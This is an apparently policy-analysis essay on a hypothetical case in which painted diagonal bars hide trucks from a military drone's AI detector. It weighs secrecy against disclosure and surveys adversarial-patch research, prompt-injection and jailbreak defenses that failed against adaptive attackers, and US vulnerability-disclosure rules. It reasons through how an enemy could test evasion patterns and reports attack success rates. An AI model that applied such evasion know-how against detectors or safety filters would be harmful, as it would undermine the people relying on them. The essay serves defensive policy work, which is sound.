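Printed patterns can fool a detector outdoors in some conditions. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022), Du, Chen and colleagues designed patterns for a particular detector and placed them on and around cars, which made it harder for that detector to find the cars in aerial images. An enemy that has never seen a drone's model would find it much harder to design such patterns, and distance, light and weather add to the difficulty.

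*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, 2022), by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. The attacker needs to know a lot about the target, and many ways of delivering the attack are impractical. An opponent can usually hide a truck more cheaply with methods that require no knowledge of any model. The study also found that combining predictions from different kinds of sensor lowers the risk further.

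This evidence supports both sides of the argument about secrecy. If an attack fails mainly for lack of knowledge, officials have good reason to guard a report that supplies it. But an enemy that can throw a tarpaulin over the truck, or park it under trees, may never look for the bars, in which case secrecy protects very little. The study predates current AI tools, which may reduce the expertise an attacker needs, but the attacker would still have to test a pattern against the real sensor.

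Testing in the field is slow because the enemy gets little feedback. Suppose the enemy builds 20 patterns on the base model, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of working on the drone. The probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent, but the enemy does not know which ones work.

To find out which patterns work, the enemy has to drive trucks down the road and see which ones the artillery hits. In the army's own test, the drone marked 46 of 50 plain trucks, or 92 percent. Assume, again with invented figures, that the guns hit half the trucks the drone marks. A truck with a useless pattern then has a 0.54 probability of surviving one pass and about a 0.05 probability of surviving five. Among 20 such patterns, about one would survive five passes by luck. To reduce a useless pattern's chance of surviving to below one in a thousand, the enemy has to test each pattern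 over 12 passes, and it loses a truck every time a pattern fails.

That assumes a drone overhead on every pass. If a drone watches only one pass in ten, and the enemy can't tell which, a truck with a useless pattern has a 0.954 probability of surviving each pass. The enemy then needs 147 passes per pattern to be equally sure. Few armies would run that experiment on purpose, but they might get the same information by accident if a contractor's trucks happen to have stripes and the drivers notice that nobody shells them.

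The test report would save the enemy all of this work, and a captured drone would save most of it, because the enemy could show patterns to the camera and see how the system responds. Secrecy therefore becomes much less valuable on the day the enemy first captures an intact drone. Whoever classified the report should reconsider its classification that day rather than wait for the next review of the guide.

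### Hiding the data, the sensor and the threshold

An army can also keep secret the information an attacker needs to search for weaknesses. For the drone, this is the vehicle pictures the vendor used for further training, the camera's resolution and usual viewing angle, and the threshold (the score above which the drone marks an object as a truck).

Each of these gaps in the enemy's knowledge makes a transfer attack less certain. Without the training pictures, the enemy cannot build a close imitation of the drone's model. Without the camera's details, it may paint bars so narrow that they blur together at the drone's altitude. The threshold matters because a pattern can lower the model's score without lowering it enough. Suppose a pattern lowers the truck's score from 0.95 to 0.60. A drone that marks everything above 0.70 will miss the truck, but one that marks everything above 0.50 will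 still find it, and the enemy will learn that the pattern failed only when the truck is shelled.

Crews can also change the threshold quickly, somewhat as an army changes the key of a cipher, but they can't quickly change the rest of the drone. Lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.50 would catch more painted trucks, but it would also mark more sheds and tractors as trucks, and somebody has to check those before the guns fire. The drone would still miss a truck whose pattern brings its score down to 0.10.

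Secrecy about these details covers weaknesses that the army has not found yet, whereas classifying the report covers only the weakness it describes. It also blocks fewer useful warnings, since the airfield staff can learn that bars defeat the base model without learning at what height the drone flies. The army therefore has reason to guard the data and settings first and to share the general finding more freely. No public experiment has compared the two kinds of secrecy on a military system, so this argument rests on how the attacks work. The exact pattern is an exception, because the test team has already tried it against the data, the camera and the threshold, and someone who has it doesn't need to know them.

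These secrets also have a limited life. An enemy who captures a drone can examine its camera immediately and can probably recover its threshold, unless the vendor designed the drone to erase its memory. The training pictures are safer from capture because the drone does not need to carry them, but someone can steal them from a contractor's server.

### The Predator video feeds

In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had been watching live video from American Predator drones. They used SkyGrabber, a Russian program for picking up music and films from satellite broadcasts, which sold for about $26. American forces had discovered the problem in late 2008, when they found drone video on a captured militant's laptop. There was no evidence that the militants could control the aircraft.

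The drones sent some of their video without encryption, so anyone with a suitable receiver could watch it. This weakness had nothing to do with AI, and American officials had known about it since the 1990s campaign in Bosnia. According to the Journal, the Pentagon had assumed that local adversaries would not know how to exploit it.

That assumption may have been sound when officials made it. By 2009 the equipment had become cheap and someone had already written the software for another purpose, so the militants didn't need the skill the Pentagon thought they lacked. An army's judgment that no enemy can find a flaw in its recognition model could become outdated in the same way if the army made it before capable AI tools were widely available and never reviewed it.

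The satellite interception case probably makes discovery look easier than it would be with the painted trucks. A militant who pointed a dish at the right satellite saw a picture on his screen and knew at once that he had succeeded, but a driver whose truck is painted with diagonal bars sees and hears nothing overhead and cannot tell whether the paint worked. People also remember the interception case because the enemy found the weakness. Weaknesses that no enemy ever found do not make the newspapers, and there is no public count of them for comparison.

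## Whether disclosure leads to repair, and secrecy to weaker systems

Opponents of secrecy often treat the claim that disclosing a flaw gets it repaired and the claim that keeping designs secret produces weaker systems as if they were one. Either can be true without the other. The drone's vendor might learn about the diagonal bars and find no way to make the model resist them, so disclosure would not lead to a repair. The army might still have avoided the flaw by having skilled attackers test the model before it bought the drone.

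### Why repairing a model is harder than patching code

Lohn and Hoffman, in their 2022 brief, described four ways in which weaknesses in machine-learning models tend to differ from those in ordinary software.

A full patch may not exist. Altered pictures, for example, still fooled the hardened image classifier more than half the time. A vendor may also decide that a repair costs too much. OpenAI noticed a bug that affected its language model GPT-3 but did not fix it. Correcting the data and retraining the model would have cost an estimated $4.6 million, and OpenAI judged the bug not serious enough to justify that. Ordinary computing has a few similar cases, such as the processor hardware flaws Spectre and Meltdown, whose fixes came slowly and made computers slower.

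Many models will therefore stay in use with flaws that their vendors know about. Lohn and Hoffman compare such models to software that its vendor no longer supports, leaving the user to carry the risk. Britain's National Health Service was badly exposed to the WannaCry attack of 2017 because it relied on Windows XP systems that had no patch for a known flaw.

Because customers tailor their models, they also have trouble telling who has a flaw. With ordinary software, a security team can read the version number to see which computers need a patch, and check a digital fingerprint for tampering. The airfield office can't tell from a version number whether its cameras miss trucks with diagonal bars, because the cameras' model has had its own further training. The office has to test the cameras, and test them again after any repair. The last difference is that most published attacks are fragile,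 though the diagonal bars are not.

It may also be unclear who should make the repair. Bieringer and colleagues list ownership of AI weaknesses among the unsolved problems. The drone's vendor could blame the base model, and the base model's developer could blame the vendor's further training.

### Defenses in 2025 and 2026

The hardened classifier, whose accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent, comes from a 2019 paper. Researchers have since built better defenses, including some for detectors like the drone's. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 of them, using 94,000 images and 94 types of patch, many of which hide a pedestrian from a detector. Its main score, average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses people or marks things that aren't people. Undefended detectors averaged about 31 against the hiding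 patches. The best defense, NutNet, raised the average to 77, although its worst result was 56. Another defense did almost as well but took about 30 seconds per image, far too slow for live video.

A defense's average result is a poor guide to how well it will work on any one model. NutNet lowered one detector's score from 65 to 64, so an army would have to test a defense on its own model before relying on it. In a smaller trial with printed patches and a phone camera, the attacks weakened as the camera moved back to nine meters. The defenses did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of facing the patch. It is uncertain how much of this applies to a painted truck seen from the air.

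Zheng and colleagues also retrained existing defenses on their collection of patches and reported an average improvement of about 15 percent, including gains against attacks not in the training set. This is fairly direct evidence that examples of attacks help people make repairs. But the examples don't have to be published, since a cleared laboratory could use a secret collection in the same way.

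A repair that stops a known attack can also cause many false alarms. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that browse websites for a user and can be misled by malicious pop-ups. When they retrained one detector on their own attack pages, successful attacks fell from about 90 percent of runs to zero for both kinds of agent tested. But false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1 percent to 39 percent for one kind of agent and 77 percent for the other. The drop to zero also appears to apply only to the original attack pages, not to pages that an attacker changes in response.

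A drone with the same trade-off would be hard to use. Suppose it passes 10 trucks and 200 harmless vehicles and sheds in a day, and marks all 10 trucks. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, it also marks 2 harmless objects, so most of its marks are right. With a rate of 39 percent, it also marks 78 harmless objects, so only 10 of its 88 marks are trucks.

Large AI companies have not solved the problem either. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) made small changes to pictures so that commercial models misread them. Across hundreds of attacks on six models, success rates ranged from 22 to 100 percent, depending on the model and the task. The team deliberately used methods that were about ten years old to show how little an attacker needs.

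### An unpatched flaw as a reason for silence or for a warning

An official who wants to classify the drone report can argue that disclosure is useful because it leads to a patch, so without a patch it helps only the attacker. Lohn and Hoffman argue the opposite, that users need the warning most when the vendor can't fix the model, because only they can then reduce the risk. Existing guidance on disclosure gives priority to patches. Under American government policy, for example, vendors are expected to patch the flaws they hear about. Lohn and Hoffman would put mitigations first for machine learning.

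The official overlooks what users can do for themselves, and the British exemption for software that is vulnerable by design doesn't account for it either. But Lohn and Hoffman's argument doesn't justify publication in the drone case. A company that sells a phone to millions of people can hardly warn them without warning attackers too. An army can warn its own people privately, as Swire observed, so the lack of a patch is a reason to tell everyone who relies on the drone, but not the public.

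The base model's other customers are harder to notify because nobody has a list of them. A public notice may be the only way to reach them all.

### Mitigations for the drone

Lohn and Hoffman complain that researchers put much more work into fixes than into other measures, such as independent sensors or processing an image before it reaches the model. The table, whose entries are invented, applies these ideas and some others to the drone.

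| Mitigation | Who has to act | What they have to know | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the heat sensor before reporting an empty road | Drone crews | Painted trucks can go unmarked in daylight | Trucks with cold engines may not show |
| Have a person watch the video | Image analysts | The same, and preferably what the bars look like | Takes staff time |
| Fly a second pass from another angle | Crews and mission planners | The angles at which the drone missed trucks | More time within range of enemy fire |
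| Smooth out sharp contrasts before the model sees the picture | The vendor's engineers | The exact pattern | May erase details of real trucks |
| Add a second model with a different base | The program office and the vendor | The name of the affected base model | Needs more computing power on board |
| Stop treating an unmarked road as an empty one | Commanders and artillery staff | The drone has this limit | Makes the drone less useful |

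As in the tear-line report, only the engineers need the exact pattern. If somebody planted the bars as a trigger, the people who collect and label the vendor's training pictures also need a warning, because the next set of pictures may contain the same trigger.

A commander could order every crew to check the heat sensor without explaining why. This keeps the vulnerability secret and works as long as the sensor is working. If the sensor breaks, a crew that has only the order will probably fly with the camera alone, while a crew that knows about the bars might wait or ask for another aircraft.

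Checking the heat sensor could prevent many misses without any repair to the model. In the range test, the drone missed 92 percent of the barred trucks. Suppose that the heat sensor misses 20 percent of trucks, independently of the camera. Both would then miss 18 percent of barred trucks (0.92 × 0.20 = 0.18), so the check would remove 80 percent of the misses. In the first example of the break-even calculation, sharing the report had to remove 38 percent of the risk to justify the added risk of a leak. Crews who always check the heat sensor would remove far more than that, but crews who check it only half the time would remove 40 percent, which is barely enough.

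This mitigation may also keep working after the enemy discovers it. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that, for planted instructions, combining detectors that work in independent ways makes evasion harder than strengthening any one of them, and that lasting defenses tend to depend on things an attacker can't easily change. Hiding the heat of a truck's engine, for example, takes more equipment and effort than painting the truck.

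### Defenses that failed against informed attackers

Experiments in which researchers attacked defenses whose workings they knew support the claim that secrecy produces weaker systems. These tests apply Kerckhoffs's rule that a sound defense should hold even when attackers know how it works.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses for image models that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven interfered with the calculation an attacker makes from a model's weights, for instance by adding random changes to the picture, but left the underlying model about as easy to fool as before. Once the team allowed for this interference, six of the seven failed completely and one failed in part. The open testing also showed that another defense, training the model on altered pictures, was worth pursuing. It held up better,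 and the model still classified 47 percent of such pictures correctly under attack.

Public criticism changed how researchers tested their defenses. In 2017 almost no one who proposed a defense had tested it against attacks designed to beat it, and by 2020 nearly everyone had. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still defeated all thirteen of the newer defenses they examined. They sent their results to the designers, and all who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

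Language model researchers repeated many of the old mistakes. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses against planted instructions and attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had tested their defenses with fixed lists of old attacks or weak automated ones. Against attackers who adapted, most of the defenses failed more than 90 percent of the time.

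The attackers in these studies did not all have the same knowledge. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) let attackers use training data and queries but not the model's weights.

| Study | Defenses tested | What the attackers had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 | The weights and the full design | 6 failed completely, 1 in part |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 | The weights and the full design | All 13 failed at least in part |
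| Mahmood and colleagues | 9 | Training data and queries, no weights | 7 improved security by less than 25 percent |
| Nasr and colleagues | 12 | From answers only to full access | Attacks succeeded over 90 percent of the time against most |
| Zhang, Zhong and colleagues | 21 setups | The design and feedback, no weights | Attacks succeeded about 92 percent of the time on average |

Some defenses do hold up under attack. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes one that combines a proven limit on which text can authorize an action with a softer, unproven defense. An attacker with full inside knowledge failed to authorize an action in 12 attempts. Twelve attempts are few, but the paper also reports an exhaustive check of the limit. The softer defense stopped 94 percent of fixed attacks and 87 percent of adaptive ones. The designers ran these tests themselves, which is a reason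 for caution given how the other defenses fared.

The experiments do not show that secret systems grow weaker over time, because the defenses that failed were mostly public. The designers of every defense in the 2020 study had released the source code or supplied it on request. Publication let other people discover that the defenses were weak, but it did not make them strong. A secret defense with the same flaw would have kept its good reputation for longer, perhaps until an enemy tested it.

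### Cleared testers who know the design

A program office that wants to know how well its defense works should give the details to people who will try to break it. Nasr and colleagues recommend this for human testers at AI companies. The testers could also be cleared engineers who work on the real drone model with access to its weights and training images. Weak defenses therefore justify informed testing, but they are a poor argument for publishing the design.

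Testing by people with inside knowledge of a weapon shows how it will perform after an enemy gains that knowledge. The army will want to know this before an enemy captures a drone. The program officials who complained to GAO that testers know too much overlooked this use.

Testers also need to try attacks that don't use the weights. Athalye's team and Mahmood's team both pointed out that some defenses hinder only attacks calculated from the weights, so an attacker without them can do better.

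Cleared testers are at a disadvantage because there are few of them. Nasr and colleagues ran a public contest with more than 500 participants. In a selected set of cases, the participants as a group succeeded every time, while an automatic search succeeded 69 percent of the time. If each tester independently has a 2 percent chance of finding a certain flaw, ten testers have an 18 percent chance of finding it, and 500 are almost certain to. An army can make up some of the difference with longer tests. It could also hold a public contest on the commercial base model and keep the drone's own model for cleared staff.

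### Comparing open and closed systems

A fair comparison of the strength of open and closed systems would be useful but is difficult. Counting known flaws doesn't show which is stronger, since an open system may have more known flaws simply because more people have looked for them.

Nasr and colleagues tested three open filters and one proprietary filter, Google's Model Armor, all designed to detect planted instructions. Attacks got past Model Armor and two of the open filters more than 90 percent of the time, and past the third open filter 71 percent of the time. Keeping its details private did not make Model Armor noticeably stronger, but one product is weak evidence about closed products in general.

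Openness doesn't automatically improve security either. Hall and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix bugs promptly. They also cite a concern that companies that profit from open software have too little incentive to maintain it. The Heartbleed bug went unnoticed for about two years, although anyone could read the code.

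None of these comparisons concerns military AI, and the differences could matter. Few outsiders could study a military model even if the army published its design, and an enemy has far fewer chances to try an attack on it than on a commercial filter.

### What hidden details add to a sound design

Secrecy can still make an attack harder. MELON, one of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested, depends partly on a hidden instruction. Attackers who knew nothing about the defense succeeded 76 percent of the time, and those who knew its full design succeeded 95 percent. Hiding the design therefore let MELON stop 24 attacks in 100 instead of 5, though it still failed most of the time.

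The gain was larger for a filter called SnapGuard, which Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested on web agents. With one kind of agent, attackers succeeded 16 percent of the time when they didn't know about the filter and 81 percent when they knew how it worked. The informed attackers could also make up to ten attempts and learn from each, so their knowledge of the filter may explain only part of the difference. Most of the other defenses failed at least 87 percent of the time even against uninformed attackers, so keeping them secret could have prevented few attacks.

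Hiding details, with a difference like SnapGuard's, would help a defender more on a battlefield than on a website, because the attacker can lose equipment with each failure. Suppose that an enemy loses a truck each time an attack fails and that every attempt has the same chance of success. At a 16 percent success rate, it loses about five trucks for each success. At 81 percent, it loses about one truck for every four successes. These percentages come from a very different system and only illustrate the effect.

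Secrecy helps only if the enemy can't buy what is being kept secret. Attack pages that Zhang, Zhong and colleagues developed against one agent also worked, without further adjustment, on two others with the same defenses, 84 to 95 percent of the time on average. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues fooled commercial models without knowing their weights or design, using pictures they had prepared on public models. If the drone's vendor adds a commercial filter to a commercial base model, an enemy can practice on copies of both.

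The army should therefore find a design that cleared testers can't easily beat, and only then hide its details. For the drone, that might mean checking the camera's readings against a heat sensor's. The army could keep the rule for combining the readings secret, but an enemy who learned it would still have to hide the truck from both sensors.

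## How weaknesses reach vendors and other agencies

A heat sensor can protect the drone's crews without help from the base model's developer, but only the developer can correct the fault for all its customers. The finding about the diagonal bars has to pass from the test team to the drone office, then to the drone's vendor, and then to the developer, which may never have dealt with an army. A different rule governs each handoff. The rules below are American, as if the army in the invented case were the US Army. Officials wrote most of them for documents and ordinary software.

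### From the test range to the base model's developer

The test team was only applying the drone's classification guide when it marked the report Secret, so it needs approval from an official with classification authority over the drone before it can write an unclassified note about the base model. The guide could have settled this in advance with separate entries for weaknesses of the drone and weaknesses of the commercial parts inside it.

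To receive the Secret report, the drone's vendor needs a facility clearance, which is the government's finding that a company may have access to classified information. Its engineers also need their own clearances. A form attached to the contract, DD Form 254, states what classified information the work involves and which guidance applies. A company that builds military drones probably has all of this in place. But if the contract paid for drones and not for repairs, the vendor can read the report and leave the weakness unfixed until the army buys a new model.

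A standard clause in defense contracts forbids contractors, with few exceptions, to release even unclassified information about the contract to outsiders without the contracting officer's written approval. An engineer at the drone's vendor who recognizes that the fault is in the base model therefore has to ask the army before telling outsiders, and the contracting officer may not see why the request matters.

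If the note stays classified, the base model's developer needs a facility clearance too. A company cannot apply for one itself, so a government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it and show that the company needs classified information for a contract. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines the company's owners and managers. A developer that sells mainly to civilians has no such contract, and many of its researchers may be foreign nationals, who do not normally qualify for a clearance. Even a cleared engineer would struggle to repair the model, because the pattern would have to be added to the training pictures, and the computers that train a commercial model are not approved to hold Secret material.

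A successful repair can reveal the weakness it fixes. Attackers routinely compare a program before and after a patch to see what the vendor changed. They could do the same with a model by trying many patterns on the old and new versions and keeping those that fool only the old one. Drones still flying with the old version would be exposed to some of those patterns. The developer could make the comparison less useful by training against hundreds of patterns at once, so that the bars do not stand out.

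Each handoff can fail, and every added handoff lowers the chance that the developer ends up with a confirmed fault. Suppose that five things have to happen: the official approves an unclassified note, the contracting officer consents, the drone's vendor sends the note, the developer's reporting desk takes it seriously, and an engineer reproduces the fault. If each has an 80 percent chance (an invented figure), and the chances are independent, all five will happen about one time in three (0.8^5 = 0.33). A direct channel between the agency and the developer is worth having because it could remove the second and third steps, which would raise the odds to about one in two.

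### Agencies that already talk to AI companies

Three bodies have some of the contacts that a drone office lacks.

| Body | Where it sits | What it could do about the base model |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Center | NSA, which is part of the Defense Department | Read the Secret report and give the developer an approved version that leaves out the drone |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The Commerce Department | Test the base model itself and tell the developer what it finds |
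| AI Security Incident Response Team | Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which the Defense Department funds | Bring several affected vendors together and agree on a publication date |

NSA set up its AI Security Center in 2023 to find and counter weaknesses in AI, and to work on them with industry. The center is the obvious place to send a classified finding first because its staff can read the whole report. Some companies may hesitate to cooperate with it because NSA also collects intelligence and might prefer that a flaw stay unfixed.

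CAISI, which took its present name in 2025, has no such conflict. It tests commercial models under voluntary agreements with their developers. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An intruder who combined them with another attack could take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The fix did not require a new model, though a fix for the diagonal bars might. OpenAI's account shows that a government tester can reach the right engineers quickly when the finding is unclassified and the developer expects to hear from the tester.

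CAISI might also produce an unclassified version of the finding. If its staff discovered the bars while testing the base model for painted markings as part of their normal work, their result would be independent of the drone report. If the army tipped them off, officials could argue that the result derives from classified information and needs the same classification. The army could suggest a broad series of tests on painted vehicles that included the bars, but even that suggestion needs approval.

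The Carnegie Mellon team works alongside the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated the disclosure of vulnerabilities in conventional software for decades. The university group could report its own discovery to the center without any clearance. The center normally publishes 45 days after it first contacts a vendor, though it can allow more time. None of these three bodies can order a company to fix a model.

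### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

An agency that learns of a flaw in a commercial product may want to exploit it instead of reporting it. American agencies decide between the two through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. The process resembles the British one but involves more departments. Its board has members from the Departments of Defense, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and the Treasury, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the White House budget office. The NSA runs the secretariat.

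An agency must submit a flaw if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The agency recommends disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret, and other agencies have five business days to say whether it concerns them. If they cannot agree, the board votes. If the flaw is to be disclosed, the agency that found it normally tells the vendor, within seven business days where possible. If the flaw is kept secret, the board reconsiders every year.

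The board weighs four kinds of interest. On defense, it asks how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much harm would follow, and whether users would install a patch. It also considers the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations, the damage to American companies if people learned that the government had kept quiet, and relations with other countries. Wide civilian use of the base model would favor disclosure. But if an enemy's drones used the same model, American commanders might want to keep the flaw secret so they could paint the bars on their own trucks.

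The charter also gives the board options between disclosure and silence. The board can tell certain users how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, inform American and allied agencies at a classified level, or inform the vendor indirectly. Any of these would suit the drone case better than a full notice to the developer.

Some flaws never reach the board, and others reach it with its options already limited. An agreement with a foreign government or a private company, such as a broker that sold the flaw to an agency, can restrict what the government may disclose. The charter also excludes poor configuration, misuse of a product's ordinary features, and the discovery that a product has no security features by design.

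Since 2019 a law has required the government to report each year to the intelligence committees in Congress, with part of the report unclassified. In the first count to become public, the government reported that it disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in 2023. The board had first considered 10 of them in earlier years, which shows that its yearly reconsideration sometimes changes a decision. The count leaves out the vulnerabilities that the government withheld, so outsiders cannot calculate what share it disclosed. They also cannot tell whether any of the 39 was in an AI model.

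### Whether a model or a weapon falls within the process

The charter defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system or its components that someone could exploit, or that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. The definition fits reasonably well, because the model is a component of the drone's information system and the bars make its output wrong. But an official wanting to keep the bars out of the process could cite the exclusion for products without security features. That exclusion, like the British exemption for "vulnerable-by-design" products, could easily be interpreted broadly enough to cover almost any model.

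A weapon that only the American military uses fits the process poorly for a different reason. The process exists to choose between repairing a product and exploiting it against somebody else, and no adversary uses the drone. The charter does make a provision for some government equipment: an agency that finds a flaw in equipment or encryption that NSA has certified tells NSA, which takes over the submission. Any other flaw in the drone is a matter for the drone office and its vendor.

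The flaw in the base model probably belongs before the board, even though the rest of the finding does not, because civilians and perhaps adversaries use that model. Test engineers who think of their work as testing a drone may never notice that they have found such a flaw. The process does not search for flaws, so the board will not consider this one unless someone submits it.

### Executive Order 14306 and its exemption

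In June 2025 President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 14306* (White House, 2025), which should have made such a submission more likely. It amended a January 2025 order, including the section on AI. The new section 5(b) gave the Secretary of Defense, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence until 1 November 2025 to "incorporate management of AI software vulnerabilities and compromises" into their agencies' existing procedures. The section mentions tracking, responding to and reporting incidents, and sharing indicators of compromise, which are traces an attack leaves behind, such as the digital fingerprint of a malicious file.

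The amended section 8(a) exempts national security systems from sections 1 through 7, apart from a provision on encryption. It also exempts systems that the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies identify as "debilitating impact systems". By law, national security systems include those used for intelligence or to command forces, and equipment that is integral to a weapon. A drone that sends targets to artillery almost certainly qualifies. The airfield cameras might, depending on how closely they are tied to a military mission. A chatbot that helps staff file travel claims would not qualify.

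Read strictly, the order requires the department to manage weaknesses in the travel chatbot but not in the drone, where a weakness is more likely to kill someone. A milder reading is possible because section 5(b) concerns the procedures that agencies run, while section 8(a) exempts particular systems. If the department must build procedures that can handle AI weaknesses, it can use them for weapons too, since nothing in the order forbids it. The January order also told the Defense Department to write comparable requirements for national security systems, and the White House left that instruction in place. Those requirements may exist, but outsiders could find that hard to check.

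The order's wording has gaps even for the systems it covers. It does not define "AI software vulnerabilities", so officials could decide that the term means faulty code around a model and not how the model responds to a painted truck. Painting a truck also leaves no malicious file to fingerprint. Section 5(b) concerns handling within and among agencies and does not mention telling the vendor.

Evidence that the Defense Department met the deadline is limited and indirect. In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed a department-wide system for reporting AI weaknesses. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, described the proposal as the first of its kind. If the department already had working procedures under section 5(b), the subcommittee either did not know about them or thought them inadequate. The department could also have changed its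 internal instructions without announcing it.

### The AI Action Plan and the Treasury's clearinghouse

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 dealt more directly with vendors. It called for agencies to share known AI vulnerabilities with the private sector "as appropriate", through the channels already used for software. It asked the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence to encourage responsible sharing as they carried out Executive Order 14306. It also proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by Homeland Security. Centers of this kind let companies in one industry exchange warnings, and banks have had one since 1999. The AI center would have passed security warnings among operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, and was not intended for drone offices.

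It is unclear what became of that center. Eleven months later, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse without mentioning the center. It put the Treasury in charge, whereas the plan had chosen Homeland Security. The order doesn't cancel the center, so if the center opens, companies will have two places to send their reports.

The clearinghouse was due by 2 July 2026. The Treasury runs it in consultation with NSA, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency and the National Cyber Director, and AI companies and infrastructure operators join voluntarily. It coordinates their searches for vulnerabilities to avoid duplicated work. The clearinghouse would be useful for an error in the drone's video decoder, which NSA could pass on without mentioning drones. It is less suited to the base model's flaw, because AI appears in this part of the order mainly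 as a tool for finding flaws in software.

The order's classified benchmarking has a similar limit, because it tests how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, not how easily someone can fool them. Officials have 60 days to develop the tests, and NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". An image model that finds trucks would fall far below that threshold. Developers may give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, and the order rules out any mandatory license.

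The tests could still improve the channel, because officials may share the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate". To read classified results, a company needs cleared staff and somewhere to keep the documents. Once it has both, NSA could also use them to report a weakness to the company. That would help the largest language model companies first and might not help any others.

The Federal Register text contains no exemption for national security systems like the one in the 2025 order, but it gives very little instruction about them. It requires the government's committee on those systems to "prioritize" their cyber defense within 30 days by taking appropriate action. This requirement does not mention vulnerabilities in AI.

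### The 2026 defense act

Congress has given more specific instructions in the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defense policy. The act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Its section 1512, reproduced in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), required a department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. A review of current practice was due to the armed services committees by 31 August.

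The policy must address threats including tampering with a model, planted instructions, model theft, jailbreaks and attacks through suppliers. The list omits inputs that fool a model without altering it, such as the diagonal bars. The word "including" allows officials to add them, but an official who starts with the listed threats would address attacks on chatbots before those on the drone. The policy must also provide training so that staff can identify and mitigate weaknesses specific to AI. This could help the airfield guards, who recorded the problem as a faulty lens. Section 1512 does not require anyone to inform a vendor.

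*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) requires the department to write a security framework that covers poisoned data, tampering, theft and procedures for reporting incidents, and then to bind contractors to it through procurement rules. The most capable systems would need protection similar to that of national security systems. "Covered" technology includes a model's weights, training data and source code.

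The section applies only to companies that have a contract or other agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host such technology. That clearly includes the drone's vendor, but it may not include the base model's developer if the vendor just bought a license that anyone can buy. Contractors would have to secure their systems and follow the reporting procedures, but the section does not require the department to tell them about faults that its own testers find.

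The department owed Congress a status update on section 1513 by 16 June 2026. In *The NDAA*, a July commentary, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) thought that Congress might have to be persistent in reviewing it. They pointed to a January memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins", although section 1513 requires the department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the security risks. There is no public confirmation that the department met this deadline or the two in section 1512. Both sections require reports to congressional committees but not publication, so the lack of confirmation does not show that the reports are late. Basumallik and colleagues also found no public material, as of 30 June, showing whether the steering committee on advanced AI required by the act existed.

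The number of vendors that must be told when a test finds a weakness is likely to grow. Basumallik and colleagues report that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered defense and intelligence agencies to revise their purchasing within 120 days so that they can quickly adopt the newest models from several companies.

### The reporting program proposed for 2027

The House subcommittee's proposal comes closest to giving the drone finding a complete route, at least inside the department. It is section 1501, "Department of Defense AI Incident and Vulnerability Reporting Program", of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800*, the draft defense act for fiscal year 2027. The Secretary of Defense would name one official to receive reports from the whole department, look for patterns in them, and issue alerts and guidance.

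The definitions are broad, and national security systems are not exempt. A covered vulnerability is an exploitable weakness or systemic issue in an AI system, or in a related component, that could materially affect a mission, compromise the system, create a safety risk or cause unintended behavior. The diagonal bars easily meet this definition, and the base model easily qualifies as a component. Covered incidents include near misses and serious losses of performance in an "operationally representative environment", such as the range test.

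The Secretary would have to require "prompt" reporting of both. The text does not specify a number of days or which employee has to file the report. The department could not punish members of the armed forces, civilian employees, contractors, or subcontractors at any level for a report made in good faith. A test engineer could therefore go to the official even if the drone office preferred to wait. The protection does not cover the university group or the allied army. It covers the base model's developer only if the developer's sale to the drone's vendor counts as a subcontract.

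The official would sort each report by the response it needs:

- **Local:** the draft requires nothing further of the official.
- **Program-level:** the official coordinates any response that seems appropriate, such as repairs, new tests, mitigations or limits on use.
- **Department-wide:** the same applies, and the official must also require a written plan of correction and confirm that any mitigations in it are in place before the system stays in operational use.

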